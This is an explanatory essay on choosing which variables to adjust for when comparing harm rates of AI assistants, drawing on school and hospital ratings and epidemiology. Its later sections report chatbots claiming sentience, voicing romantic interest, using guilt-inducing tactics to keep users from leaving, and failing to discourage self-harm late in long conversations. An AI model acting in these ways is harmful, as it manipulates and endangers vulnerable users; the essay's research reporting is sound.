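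For example, suppose that 20% of people are vulnerable in a way that nobody has measured. Their risk of harm is 20 in 10,000 and everyone else's is 1 in 10,000, whichever assistant they use and however long they use it. A researcher randomly assigns people to A or B. All the vulnerable people become heavy users, as do half of the other people assigned to B but none of the others assigned to A. Both assistants have 4.8 harms per 10,000 users. Yet among heavy users the rate is 20 per 10,000 on A and only 7.3 on B, because B's heavy users include many people who were never at much risk. Adjusting for usage therefore makes B look much safer, even though the direct effect of the choice of assistant is zero for everyone.

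### What schools do and where they are

Education researchers faced a similar choice when governments began publishing school results. In Britain the results were meant to help parents choose a school, while some US states used test results to award cash bonuses to schools. Raudenbush and Willms (1995), in *The Estimation of School Effects*, argued that these two uses need different estimates, which they called Type A and Type B. (The letters have nothing to do with assistants A and B.)

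They treat a pupil's result as a sum of parts, including the school's practice, its context and the pupil's own background. Practice covers leadership, teaching and the use of resources. Context covers things the staff don't control, such as local unemployment and the social mix of the other pupils. The Type A effect is practice plus context, and the Type B effect is practice alone. In the previous section's terms, Type A is the total effect of attending the school, and Type B is like a direct effect with context held fixed.

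A parent and an official can have good reason to rank the same schools in opposite orders. Suppose one school's practice adds 2 points to a pupil's result and its context adds 6, while another's practice adds 5 and its context takes away 4. A parent should prefer the first school, because it adds 8 points in total and the second adds 1. But an official awarding bonuses for good teaching should prefer the second, because its practice adds 5 points and the first school's adds 2.

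Type B is much harder to estimate. For Type A, researchers mainly need good measures of the pupils when they enter, especially their earlier attainment and social background. For Type B, they also have to separate practice from context, which may be correlated. If schools in favourable areas gain 10 points from context and also attract better teachers, who add 3, a regression that adjusts for context will remove all 13 points from the comparison, including the 3 from better teaching. To avoid this, researchers have to measure practice itself, which most studies don't do.

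California's assessment programme compared each school with the 100 schools closest to it in social status. Raudenbush and Willms regard this as a kind of Type B estimate, which is biased whenever practice and context are correlated. Another common method averages the gaps between pupils' actual and predicted results and usually produces a blend of Type A and Type B that answers neither question.

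The boundary between practice and context is also blurred. Raudenbush and Willms give the example of pressure from parents to do well, which looks like context but which a school can increase through its homework policy. The boundary is even less clear for an AI developer. A school can't move to another town, but a developer decides where to advertise, what to charge and whom to admit, and these decisions partly determine much of what looks like its product's context.

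### Who is asking

A parent choosing an assistant for a teenager needs to know its total effect on teenagers like theirs, whether the harm comes from the model's answers, the hours spent using it or material other users have shared on the app.

A standard hospital rating would not give the parent this information. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a report for CMS by a committee of statisticians, describes one hospital with an expected death rate of 6% and another, which takes extremely sick patients, with an expected rate of 16%. If both perform as expected, each has a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1.0. The ratio is a fair judgement of each hospital, but it doesn't show a particular patient which one to choose, since a hospital that does well on average may do badly with that kind of patient.

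A regulator judging a developer also needs a total effect, usually for the people who use the product. The regulator should adjust for differences that existed before first use, but not for anything the developer caused. Ash and colleagues make the same point about a hospital's special cardiac care unit. If the unit saves lives, the hospital's rating should include that benefit, so the model of expected deaths must not adjust for whether a hospital has such a unit.

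An insurer that covers a developer's liability wants to know how many claims to expect and cares less about what causes them. It can use anything it knows when the policy starts, including last year's complaints and hours of use, even if the product caused them. Iezzoni's *Getting Started and Defining Terms* describes similar models in health insurance, called prospective models, which use one year's records to predict the next year's costs. They typically explain less than 25% of the variation in future costs, but Medicare still uses them in setting payments. Even if hours of use predict claims, though, cutting the hours might not reduce the claims.

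Engineers looking for a fault need direct effects, preferably several, more than anyone else does. If B is more harmful than A overall but equally harmful at every level of use, they should look at whatever makes people use B so heavily. If a gap appears only among heavy users, the fault is more likely to be in how the model behaves late in a long conversation.

### Predicting deaths and excusing them

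The difference between the insurer's question and the regulator's is central to a long argument about hospital volume, the number of patients a hospital treats for a given condition. Studies have fairly consistently found higher death rates at low-volume hospitals, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Statisticians disagree about whether Medicare's ratings should use this finding.

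Small hospitals produce little data. A hospital that admits two heart-attack patients can only have a death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. CMS therefore combines each hospital's own result with the result for an average hospital, and gives the average more weight when the hospital has fewer patients. This method, called shrinkage, prevents large swings in ratings from year to year, but it also gives a very small hospital a rating close to average almost regardless of what happens there.

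*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) tested this approach on Medicare's heart-attack patients. The researchers fitted models to two years of admissions and checked them against the following six months. In that period, 28.3% of the 1,302 patients at low-volume hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 12.4% at high-volume hospitals. Much of the gap came from case mix, since patients at low-volume hospitals were on average almost seven years older. When the researchers matched each of them with five similar patients at high-volume hospitals, the death rate among the high-volume matches was 19.8%.

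That left a gap of 8.5 percentage points between similar patients. A model like the one CMS used predicted death rates of 23.1% and 21.6% for the same two groups, so it missed most of the gap. A version that allowed death rates to vary with volume predicted 28.4% and 20.7%.

Volume clearly helps to predict deaths, but where it enters the calculation determines whether a small hospital's rating reflects the extra deaths associated with low volume. A hospital's rating is its predicted deaths divided by its expected deaths. Predicted deaths are the stabilised estimate of how its patients do there. For example, a hospital might be so small that its own results carry almost no weight in that estimate. Its patients might have a 20% death rate at a typical hospital, while similar patients at hospitals of its size have a 28% death rate.

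| Where the analyst uses volume | Predicted deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nowhere | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| In predicted deaths only | 28% | 20% | 1.4 |
| In both | 28% | 28% | 1.0 |

Leaving volume out hides the problem by assuming that the hospital is average. If volume is used in both places, the hospital is compared only with others that are equally small, which excuses the problem. Ash and colleagues firmly reject using any hospital characteristic to set expected deaths, but they are more open to using such characteristics to stabilise predicted deaths, and they made testing this a top priority.

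They were wary of volume in particular, even for that purpose. A hospital may have few patients because it gave poor care in the past, which would make volume partly a consequence of quality. Low volume may also be a sign that the model doesn't account for how sick a small hospital's patients are. And some small hospitals are good, so it would be unfair to pull their ratings towards those of other small hospitals.

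The effect on ratings can be large. In *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020) studied 115,084 Medicare patients who had a heart valve replaced. As a group, hospitals with fewer than 25 cases had 1.90 times as many deaths as expected, but the standard method gave them a median ratio of 1.02. It rated 93 of these hospitals three stars out of five. When the researchers shrank each hospital's result towards those of hospitals with similar volumes, 56 of the 93 dropped to one or two stars. The researchers accept that some of the 56 may be good hospitals, and that it may be impossible to tell which ones from so few cases.

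A new AI company presents the same difficulty. If serious harm affects 1 user in 10,000 each year, a company with 5,000 users and an average product has about a 60% chance of recording no serious harm in a given year. A parent, an insurer or a regulator could reasonably use the safety records of other small developers to estimate the company's likely harm rate, but the regulator should not allow the company a higher rate because it is small.

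### Markers of a mediator

Analysts often adjust for a mediator without realising it, because the variable they measured is only a sign of the mediator. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) covers this case by defining over-adjustment bias as control for an intermediate variable, or a descending proxy for one, on a causal path from exposure to outcome. A descending proxy is something the mediator causes, such as the number of messages a person sends because they have come to rely on an assistant.

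Their simplest model has four variables. The exposure E (the product) changes an unmeasured mediator U (reliance), and U changes both the outcome D (harm, here measured on a continuous scale) and the marker M (messages). Leaving out the constants, the equations are

U = βU·E + error

M = βM·U + error

D = βD·U + error

Each β is the change in the variable on the left when the variable next to it rises by one unit. E affects D only through U, so its total effect is βD·βU. If the errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, a regression that adjusts for M will instead estimate the effect of E as

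βD·βU / (1 + βM²).

Suppose βD and βU are both 1, so the true total effect is 1. The adjusted estimate is 0.5 if βM is 1, and 0.2 if βM is 2. The better the marker tracks the mediator, the more of the effect the adjustment removes. More data will not correct the estimate, since the formula doesn't depend on the number of people in the study.

The adjusted figure also differs from the direct effect, which is 0 in this model because the product affects harm only through reliance. An analyst who adjusts for messages and gets 0.5 might wrongly conclude that half of the harm comes by some other route.

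In the linear model, however, adjusting for something that affects the mediator but isn't affected by the product leaves the total effect unchanged. For example, a person's free time before first use might influence how much they come to rely on an assistant.

Schisterman and colleagues illustrate the problem with data on about 10 million US births from 1999 to 2001. Babies whose mothers reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as other babies (95% confidence interval 2.41 to 2.56). After stratifying by birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03 (1.97 to 2.09). The study is so large that the difference between the two figures isn't due to chance.

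Birth weight could be a confounder or a marker of a mediator, and as with the table for assistants A and B, the data fit either explanation. It would be a marker of a mediator if smoking slowed the baby's development in the womb, and poor development led both to low weight and to death. Some analysts would take the drop as evidence of a confounder because they adjust for any variable that noticeably changes the estimate, but the estimate would drop in either case.

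A baby's weight at birth can't have influenced whether the mother smoked before pregnancy, which is a good reason not to adjust for birth weight when estimating the total effect of smoking. The total effect may still not be 2.49, because mothers who smoke may differ from other mothers in ways that also affect their babies. The direct effect may not be 2.03 either. If an unmeasured condition such as a malformation both lowers birth weight and causes death, comparing babies of the same weight creates the same kind of bias as comparing heavy users with one another did in the example about vulnerable people.

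Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, warned that estimates from observational studies can be biased whether or not the analyst adjusts for a variable measured after treatment. He described two situations in which adjusting may still be advisable. In one, the later variable stands in for an important earlier one that nobody recorded, as when test scores from the second year of high school replace scores from before high school. In the other, the groups differ a lot on a later variable that the treatment probably didn't affect much.

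Both could arise with AI assistants. If nobody asked users about distress before first use, a questionnaire from their first day may be the best substitute. If far more of B's users than A's live alone a month after first use, the difference probably existed beforehand, since an assistant is unlikely to change many people's living arrangements in a month. Rosenbaum advised checking how the conclusions change under a range of plausible assumptions about how much the treatment affected the variable. For the questionnaire, that would mean recalculating the comparison assuming the assistant caused none, a tenth or a third of the reported distress.

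### Harm that a developer could not have prevented

A developer might accept all of this and still object that it should answer only for harm it could have prevented. Similarly, teachers should not lose a bonus because a local factory closed. This objection is the best argument for adjusting for a mediator, and it is why Raudenbush and Willms wanted a Type B effect.

The argument sometimes supports using the direct effect. Suppose a mobile operator decides, without consulting the developer, to let its customers use assistant A without paying for data, and this raises the share of heavy users to 30% on A, compared with 10% on B. The two groups are otherwise alike, and on both assistants the risk is 11 in 10,000 for heavy users and 1 in 10,000 for light users. A then has 4 harms per 10,000 users and B has 2. The total effect of using A instead of B is 2 extra harms per 10,000 users, which a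 parent whose child would get the free data should take seriously. But the direct effect is zero at both levels of use, and if A's developer had no influence over how heavily people used the product, zero is the fairer measure of its conduct.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose that reminders to take a break would have reduced A's share of heavy users from 30% to 20%. A would then have had 3 harms per 10,000 instead of 4, so its developer could have prevented 1 of the 2 extra harms. Neither the total effect nor the direct effect gives this preventable share. Estimating it requires evidence about what the reminders would have done, ideally from an experiment.

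So the argument justifies holding a mediator fixed only if the developer could not have changed it through design, pricing, access rules or anything else it controls. The analyst must also measure the mediator accurately, and the mediator and the harm must share no unmeasured causes. How heavily people use a product usually fails the first condition, because the developer can influence it.

US courts treat employers similarly. According to Ash and colleagues, expert witnesses in discrimination cases typically can't adjust their regressions for variables that the employer controls, such as rank or job title. If a company pays men and women of the same rank equally but rarely promotes women, adjusting for rank would hide the discrimination.

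A harm can also look unpreventable when nobody has tried to prevent it. The dispute over poverty raised a similar worry about hospitals, and Iezzoni quotes the health researcher Patrick Romano, who warned that adjusting for members' social background could "excuse" health plans that had failed to close avoidable gaps in preventive care. Likewise, even if every assistant on the market draws lonely people into heavy use, a developer might have been able to build one that doesn't.

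## Sorting the candidate variables before looking at results

After choosing the question, an analyst has to decide which variables to adjust for, and a large AI company may hold dozens on each user. Even 12 optional variables give 4,096 possible combinations. An analyst who tries enough of them will probably find one that makes a favoured product look good, so the analyst should settle the list of variables before anyone sees an adjusted result.

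CMS asks designers of hospital measures to state in advance how they expect each risk factor to relate to the outcome. It also asks them to publish all the variables they considered, along with the ones they kept. A similar procedure for AI products would have five steps.

1. Fix first use as the starting point, and define it for a person, not an account. Someone who opens a new account after a ban is not a new user.
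2. List the candidate variables, including important ones that nobody recorded, such as distress before first use.
3. Draw the arrows between the product, the harm and the variables.
4. Sort the variables into those to adjust for, those to leave out and those to report separately.
5. Write down the reason for each decision, and give a dated copy to someone outside the company before running the adjusted comparison. If the list has to change later, publish the results from both versions.

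The first step matters because the same variable can play different roles at different times. In *Principles of confounder selection*, VanderWeele (2019) gives the example of a study of exercise and heart disease. Heavy people may exercise less, but exercise also changes people's weight, so researchers who measure both at once can't tell whether weight is a confounder or a mediator. VanderWeele suggests using weight measured in an earlier round of the study. For AI products, the equivalent is to use, for example, loneliness measured before people first use the product.

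### The back-door criterion

Suppose an analyst has drawn these four paths between the choice of product and harm, and there are no others.

```
1. product <-- distress before first use --> harm
2. product <-- country --> local mental-health care --> harm
3. product <-- love of new apps --> meditation app <-- poor sleep --> harm
4. product --> length of conversation --> harm
```

The first three are back-door paths, which start with an arrow pointing into the product. They can create an association between product and harm even if the product has no effect on harm. The fourth is a path through which the product causes harm, so an analyst who wants the total effect should not adjust for the variables on it.

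The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a test, the back-door criterion, for choosing adjustments from such a diagram. The analyst first crosses out every variable that the product affects, here only conversation length, and then checks each back-door path. A path with no collider is open until the analyst adjusts for something on it. A path with a collider is closed, but adjusting for the collider, or for something it causes, opens it. A set of variables is sufficient if adjusting for all of them leaves every back-door path closed.

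In this example the analyst should adjust for distress. Adjusting for either country or local care will close the second path, so the analyst can use whichever has better data. The third path needs no adjustment because the meditation app is a collider, which already closes it. Adjusting for the app would open the path, and the analyst would then also have to adjust for poor sleep or love of new apps to close it again.

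With a sufficient set, stratification gives the right answer. Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022), in *Confounder Selection*, state the formula, which for assistant B amounts to

harm rate if everyone used B = sum over groups of (harm rate among B's users in the group × the group's share of all users).

The analyst does the same for A and compares the two rates. Every group must contain users of both products, or one of the rates will be missing.

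### VanderWeele's rule

To draw a complete diagram with 12 variables, the analyst has to know how the variables in each of 66 pairs are related, as well as how each variable is linked to the product and the harm. VanderWeele's rule only requires knowing whether each variable influences which product people use and whether it influences their risk of harm.

For variables fixed before first use, the rule is to adjust for those that influence the choice of product, harm, or both, but to leave out any variable known to affect harm only through the choice of product (an instrument). If a confounder was not measured, the rule is to include a stand-in for it, such as earlier prescriptions for antidepressants when distress itself was not measured.

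In the diagram, the rule selects distress, country, local care and poor sleep. It also selects love of new apps, unless the analyst knows that this variable is an instrument. It leaves out the meditation app, which influences neither product nor harm. A stricter rule that kept only common causes of product and harm would drop local care, because care doesn't influence which assistant people choose. Dropping it would be a mistake if the data on country were missing, since only local care could then close the second path.

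Adjusting for an instrument can increase bias. Suppose a phone maker installs B on every second phone it ships, and the phone affects which assistant people use but has no other link to harm. Some people use B because it came with their phone, and others because they are distressed and like its manner. Comparing only people with the same kind of phone removes the reason unrelated to harm, so distress explains more of the remaining difference in which assistant people use. If nobody measured distress, this makes the bias worse.

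Without the two changes, the rule is guaranteed to select a sufficient set of variables if the measured variables contain one. But usage data can't show whether they do. Guo and colleagues point out that when they don't, the rule can leave more bias than adjusting for everything measured before first use. AI companies may well usually be in this situation, because they rarely know how distressed people were before they started using the product.

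*Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) notes that, if the causal diagram is wrong, standard procedures can produce an invalid adjustment set without the user realising. If two diagrams are plausible, the analyst should write both down in advance and report a result for each.

### Shortcuts that fail

Many analysts skip the diagram and adjust for everything available, or keep whichever variables improve the model's predictions or change its estimate. Adjusting for everything means adjusting for mediators such as conversation length. A long list can cause problems even if it contains only variables from before first use. *Confounder selection strategies targeting stable treatment effect estimators* (2020) warns that it can reduce statistical power and add bias in samples of limited size.

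*Controls*, an online chapter on regression, has simulations that show what is wrong with the other two habits. Each uses 10,000 invented observations, so the true effect is known. (R² is again the share of variation explained.)

| Role of the added variable | True effect | Estimate without it | Estimate with it | R² without it | R² with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confounder | 2 | 3.49 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
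| Mediator | 1 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Collider like the meditation app | 2 | 2.01 | 2.80 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Instrument, with a hidden confounder | 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Adding the variable raised R² in all four cases but improved the estimate only for the confounder. A common rule of thumb is to keep any variable that changes the estimate by more than 10%. Each of the four variables changed it by at least 39%, so an analyst following the rule would have kept them all.

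The 10% rule has another problem when the outcome is common and the analyst reports an odds ratio. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to A or B, and half of each group is lonely. Over a year, 50% of the lonely people assigned to A become heavily attached to it, as do 75% of those assigned to B. Among everyone else, the rates are 10% for A and 25% for B. The odds ratio is 3 among both lonely people and the rest, but 2.3 for everyone together. Adjusting for loneliness changes the estimate by 29%, even though random assignment means there is no confounding. The difference is negligible for rare harms.

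Statistical selection can still shorten a list that the analyst has already sorted. VanderWeele explains that dropping variables unrelated to the outcome, one at a time, leaves a sufficient set if the full list was sufficient and every test gives the right answer. But the usual confidence intervals are not valid after such a search. Newer tools still require judgement. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) scores measured variables by how much they contribute to confounding, and warns against treating the scores as proof that a set is sufficient.

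### M-bias

The statistician Donald Rubin has defended adjusting for everything measured before treatment, on the grounds that an observational study should imitate a randomised experiment, which balances all such variables. The main objection is M-bias, the bias from adjusting for a collider like the meditation app. (The name comes from the shape of the diagram when the two hidden causes are at the top.)

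Suppose half of people love new apps and, independently, 20% sleep badly. The chance of having a meditation app is 10% for people with neither trait, 50% for people with one and 90% for people with both. Poor sleepers have a 20 in 10,000 risk of harm and everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 risk, whichever assistant they use. If 60% of app lovers and 40% of other people choose assistant B, both assistants have 4.8 harms per 10,000 users.

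After adjusting for the meditation app, the rates are 5.0 for A and 4.6 for B, so B wrongly looks 8% safer. Fewer of A's users love new apps, so those who have a meditation app are more likely than B's to have it because they sleep badly. If all the app lovers chose B and everyone else chose A, B would wrongly look 41% safer.

*To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) calculates the size of M-bias in linear models where every variable has a variance of 1. The bias is roughly the product of the strengths of four arrows. Adjusting for the collider gives a bias of 0.0016 if each arrow is 0.2, and 0.008 if each is 0.3. By the same method, ignoring a confounder with two arrows of 0.2 gives a bias of 0.04, which is 25 times the M-bias from arrows of that strength.

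They also considered a variable that is both a confounder and a collider of this kind. When all six arrows have a strength of 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and 0.0017 with it. Adjusting was better in 71% to 75% of the range they examined, and was worse mainly when the relationships were very strong.

Pearl's best-known example concerns smoking and lung cancer. Rubin had wanted to adjust for seat-belt use, and Pearl objected that seat-belt use might reflect two separate attitudes, one towards social norms, which affects smoking, and one towards health, which affects cancer. Ding and Miratrix reply that attitudes to health probably affect smoking too, and that income and family background probably shape both attitudes. If either is true, adjusting for seat-belt use is usually the better choice. The same reply applies to the meditation app, because poor sleepers may prefer an assistant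 that is good company at night. Poor sleep would then be a confounder, and the app would be a rough measure of it.

*Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) cites work estimating that M-bias is typically below 5%, but can be 10% to 25% when the causes interact or the variables are very common. So it is usually worth adjusting for a plausible confounder that predates first use, even if it might also be a collider. It is better to leave out a variable that neither affects anything nor stands in for a confounder.

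Colliders that arise after first use are more dangerous because the product can affect them directly. Suppose an analyst studies only people who contacted customer support, and the product affects who does so. If an unmeasured vulnerability triples both the chance of contacting support and the risk of harm on each assistant, the formula from Banack and colleagues implies that the ratio of harm rates could be too high by a factor of up to 3.2.

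### Timing and influence

People often merge the test of whether a variable arose after first use with the test of whether the developer can influence it. In hospital comparisons, the start-of-care rule covers the first test, and the second may seem to add little because a hospital has limited control over who falls ill nearby. But an AI developer has much more control over who its users are. Together, the two tests sort the variables into four groups.

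| | Developer can't influence it | Developer can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before first use | A user's prior illness | The age mix, shaped by marketing |
| Arises after first use | A bereavement during months of use | Conversation length |

Prior illness is the simplest case. If it affects harm or the choice of product, the analyst should adjust for it.

The age mix is harder to classify. Suppose 10% of A's users are teenagers, compared with 30% of B's because B advertised to them. On both assistants, the risk of harm is 2 in 10,000 for adults and 8 in 10,000 for teenagers, so A has 2.6 harms per 10,000 users and B has 3.8. B cannot change a user's age, and the same people would face the same risk on either product, so the age-adjusted ratio of 1.0 is the right total effect.

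But that ratio doesn't measure the effect of the advertising. If the extra teenagers would otherwise have used A, the campaign moved harm from one company's record to the other's without adding any. If they would otherwise have used no assistant and faced a risk of 5 in 10,000, the campaign added 3 harms for every 10,000 teenagers it recruited. The analyst should adjust for age but also publish each product's age mix and harm rate among teenagers, so that the adjustment doesn't hide whom the developer recruited.

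A bereavement after first use isn't a mediator, because the assistant didn't cause it. It also can't have influenced which assistant the person first chose. If the two groups were alike at the start, bereavements should be about equally common in both, so adjusting for them is unnecessary.

The grid alone can't settle whether to adjust for bereavement. Grieving people may switch to a different assistant, in which case bereavement confounds any comparison of the assistants they used afterwards. A company may also know about a bereavement only because the user mentioned it, and whether users mention it depends partly on how the assistant talks. An official death record avoids this second problem. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026), which covers studies that compare changes over time between groups, concludes that whether to adjust for a later value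 of a variable depends on what drives its changes.

Conversation length is determined after first use, and the developer can influence it, so an analyst who wants the total effect should not adjust for it. Adjusting for such a mediator can make the more harmful product look better or worse than it is. Wang (2017) found in simulations that the direction of the error depends on whether the product raises or lowers the mediator and whether the mediator raises or lowers harm. For example, if product B sends more people to a crisis line and the calls prevent harm, adjusting for calls hides that benefit.

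The analyst still needs the diagram, because variables in the same cell of the grid can need different treatment. A meditation app installed years ago falls in the same cell as prior illness, but only the illness needs adjustment. The analyst should also sort each variable according to the measurement the company has. A user's age is fixed before first use, but if the company guesses it from three months of conversation, the guess should be sorted as a variable set after first use.

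The verdicts below are for the total effect, not for a direct effect.

| Variable | Fixed before first use? | Can the developer influence it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Yes | Partly, by choosing where to launch | Adjust |
| Language | Yes, for a person's main language | Partly, through translation and marketing | Adjust for the main language, not the language of later chats |
| Age | Yes | Yes, through marketing and access rules | Adjust for age at first use, and report teenagers separately |
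| Topic of first message | Nearly, since the user writes it before any reply | Yes, through suggested prompts | Adjust if the app suggested nothing; otherwise report results both ways |
| Subscription tier | No | Yes, through prices and limits | Don't adjust; use income before first use if known |
| Conversation length | No | Yes | Don't adjust |
| Refusals met | No | Yes, through training | Don't adjust; refusing is part of how the product behaves |
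| Jailbreak attempts | No | Partly | Don't adjust; look for evidence of intent from before first use |
| Memory of past chats | No | Yes | Don't adjust; it is a feature of the product |
| Tool access | No | Yes | Don't adjust; compare the products as people get them |
| Safety flags | No | Yes, by changing the detector | Don't adjust, even if flags predict harm well |
| Bans | No | Yes | Don't adjust, and keep banned users in the count |

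## Conversation length

The length of a conversation depends on both the user and the product. One person may talk to an assistant for hours because they planned to, while another may plan to ask a single question but continue for hours because of how the assistant replied. A fair comparison should remove differences between users and keep differences caused by the products, but adjusting for length removes both.

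### How products prolong conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot presenting itself as sentient, and had a language model label every message. On a sample of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

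The researchers found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

Moore and colleagues caution that such messages could either promote excessive use or result from it, and their regression can't determine which. Suppose one conversation has 1,000 messages and another 100. At the halfway point, 500 messages remain in the longer one and 50 in the shorter one, so comparing them at the same relative position amounts to comparing their total lengths. If people declare their love only after several hundred messages, the declarations will appear only in long conversations. The regression will then link declarations to length even if they never kept anyone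 talking.

Many of the study's participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without any unharmed users for comparison, the study can't show how often long romantic conversations end badly. It also can't rank developers, since 81% of the chats with a known model were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before announcing that it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 such farewells, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

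The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The multiple applies only to engagement after the goodbye. If people would otherwise send half a message on average, a 14-fold increase means 7 messages, which adds little to a conversation of 500 messages but more than doubles one of 5.

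So a product can make conversations longer, at least in this way. Whether the developer intended this doesn't matter for the comparison, because the added time carries the same risk either way.

### A trial that adjusts for usage

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the four-week study and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (anything they liked, a daily personal topic or a daily impersonal topic), which made nine groups. They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

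The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that disrupts the rest of a person's life). People spent an estimated average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the versions probably caused these differences, so usage is a mediator.

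The main statistical models nevertheless adjust for daily usage. With that adjustment, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than people who used text on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. They were also slightly less lonely and showed slightly less problematic use.

These coefficients compare people who used different versions for the same number of minutes a day. They would interest a designer who wants to know whether a minute of speech is worse than a minute of text. But if a company moved its users from text to the engaging voice, they would also spend more time using it, and the coefficients leave out the effect of that extra time. The coefficients may also be inaccurate estimates of the direct effects, because people chose how long to use the version they were given.

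None of the paper's regression tables omits usage. However, a rough version of the missing result can be worked out, because in a linear regression

difference without adjustment = adjusted difference + (coefficient for usage × difference in usage).

This follows from the arithmetic, so it holds whether or not usage causes dependence. In the trial, each additional standard deviation of daily usage was associated with 0.106 points more dependence. A standard deviation was about 2.7 minutes, judging from the published confidence intervals for usage. The engaging voice added 1.81 minutes, or 0.67 standard deviations, so the difference in dependence without the adjustment is about −0.114 + 0.106 × 0.67 = −0.04.

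| Engaging voice compared with text | With adjustment for usage | Without it (approximate) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loneliness, scale of 1 to 4 | −0.034 | −0.01 |
| Time with other people, 0 to 5 | +0.030 | −0.01 |
| Emotional dependence, 1 to 5 | −0.114 | −0.04 |
| Problematic use, 1 to 5 | −0.041 | −0.01 |

The engaging voice still doesn't look meaningfully worse than text, but about two-thirds of its apparent advantage on loneliness, dependence and problematic use is gone. All of these differences are small in every column.

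The adjusted differences may also be due to chance. Their table lists 981 observations, but its degrees of freedom match 4,905, which is every participant counted five times. If the analysis treated those 4,905 rows as independent, its standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5). After correcting for that, only two of the six comparisons between a voice and text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use would remain statistically significant, both for the engaging voice. A separate model that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person found no significant difference between the versions on any outcome.

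Two other choices in the trial involve events after first use. The researchers took their starting values for dependence and problematic use from a survey at the end of the first week, so adjusting for them removes any difference the versions had made by then. They also excluded people who averaged fewer than 10 messages per session. If one version encouraged short sessions, the results would leave out more of its light users.

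The trial found that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and spent less time with other people. But the trial didn't assign how long each person used the chatbot, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all does harm.

### Safety late in a conversation

Long conversations can be dangerous in themselves. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations to language models. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Developers can change how their models behave late in a conversation, so this hazard is not fixed.

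OpenAI warned in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges. A news report from the time, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, quotes the company's example. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it interprets a later request. In internal tests on long conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

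OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe responses to 60%, which removes a third of the unsafe ones, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters of them. The tests don't directly measure harm to users, but they are evidence that the same developer can make a conversation of a given length safer or more dangerous.

A developer can therefore reduce harm either by making long conversations safer or by having fewer of them. Assistant B from the first section has 10.5 harms per 10,000 users because half of its users have long conversations, which are 20 times as risky as short ones. Halving the risk of long conversations reduces the figure to 5.5, and halving the number of users who have them reduces it to 5.75. The benefits are nearly equal, but a comparison that adjusts for length would show only the first. A developer judged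 on that comparison would have no reason to reduce the number of long conversations.

The same OpenAI update also covers risks that build up over several conversations. ChatGPT can now keep short notes about earlier signs of danger, called safety summaries, and use them in later chats. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These risks also make it harder to adjust for length, because the length of a single conversation is a poor measure of how much a person has talked to the product if, for example, they talk all night but open a new chat every ten minutes.

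### Agents that keep working

The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The length of an agent's run depends partly on the task and partly on how readily the model gives up.

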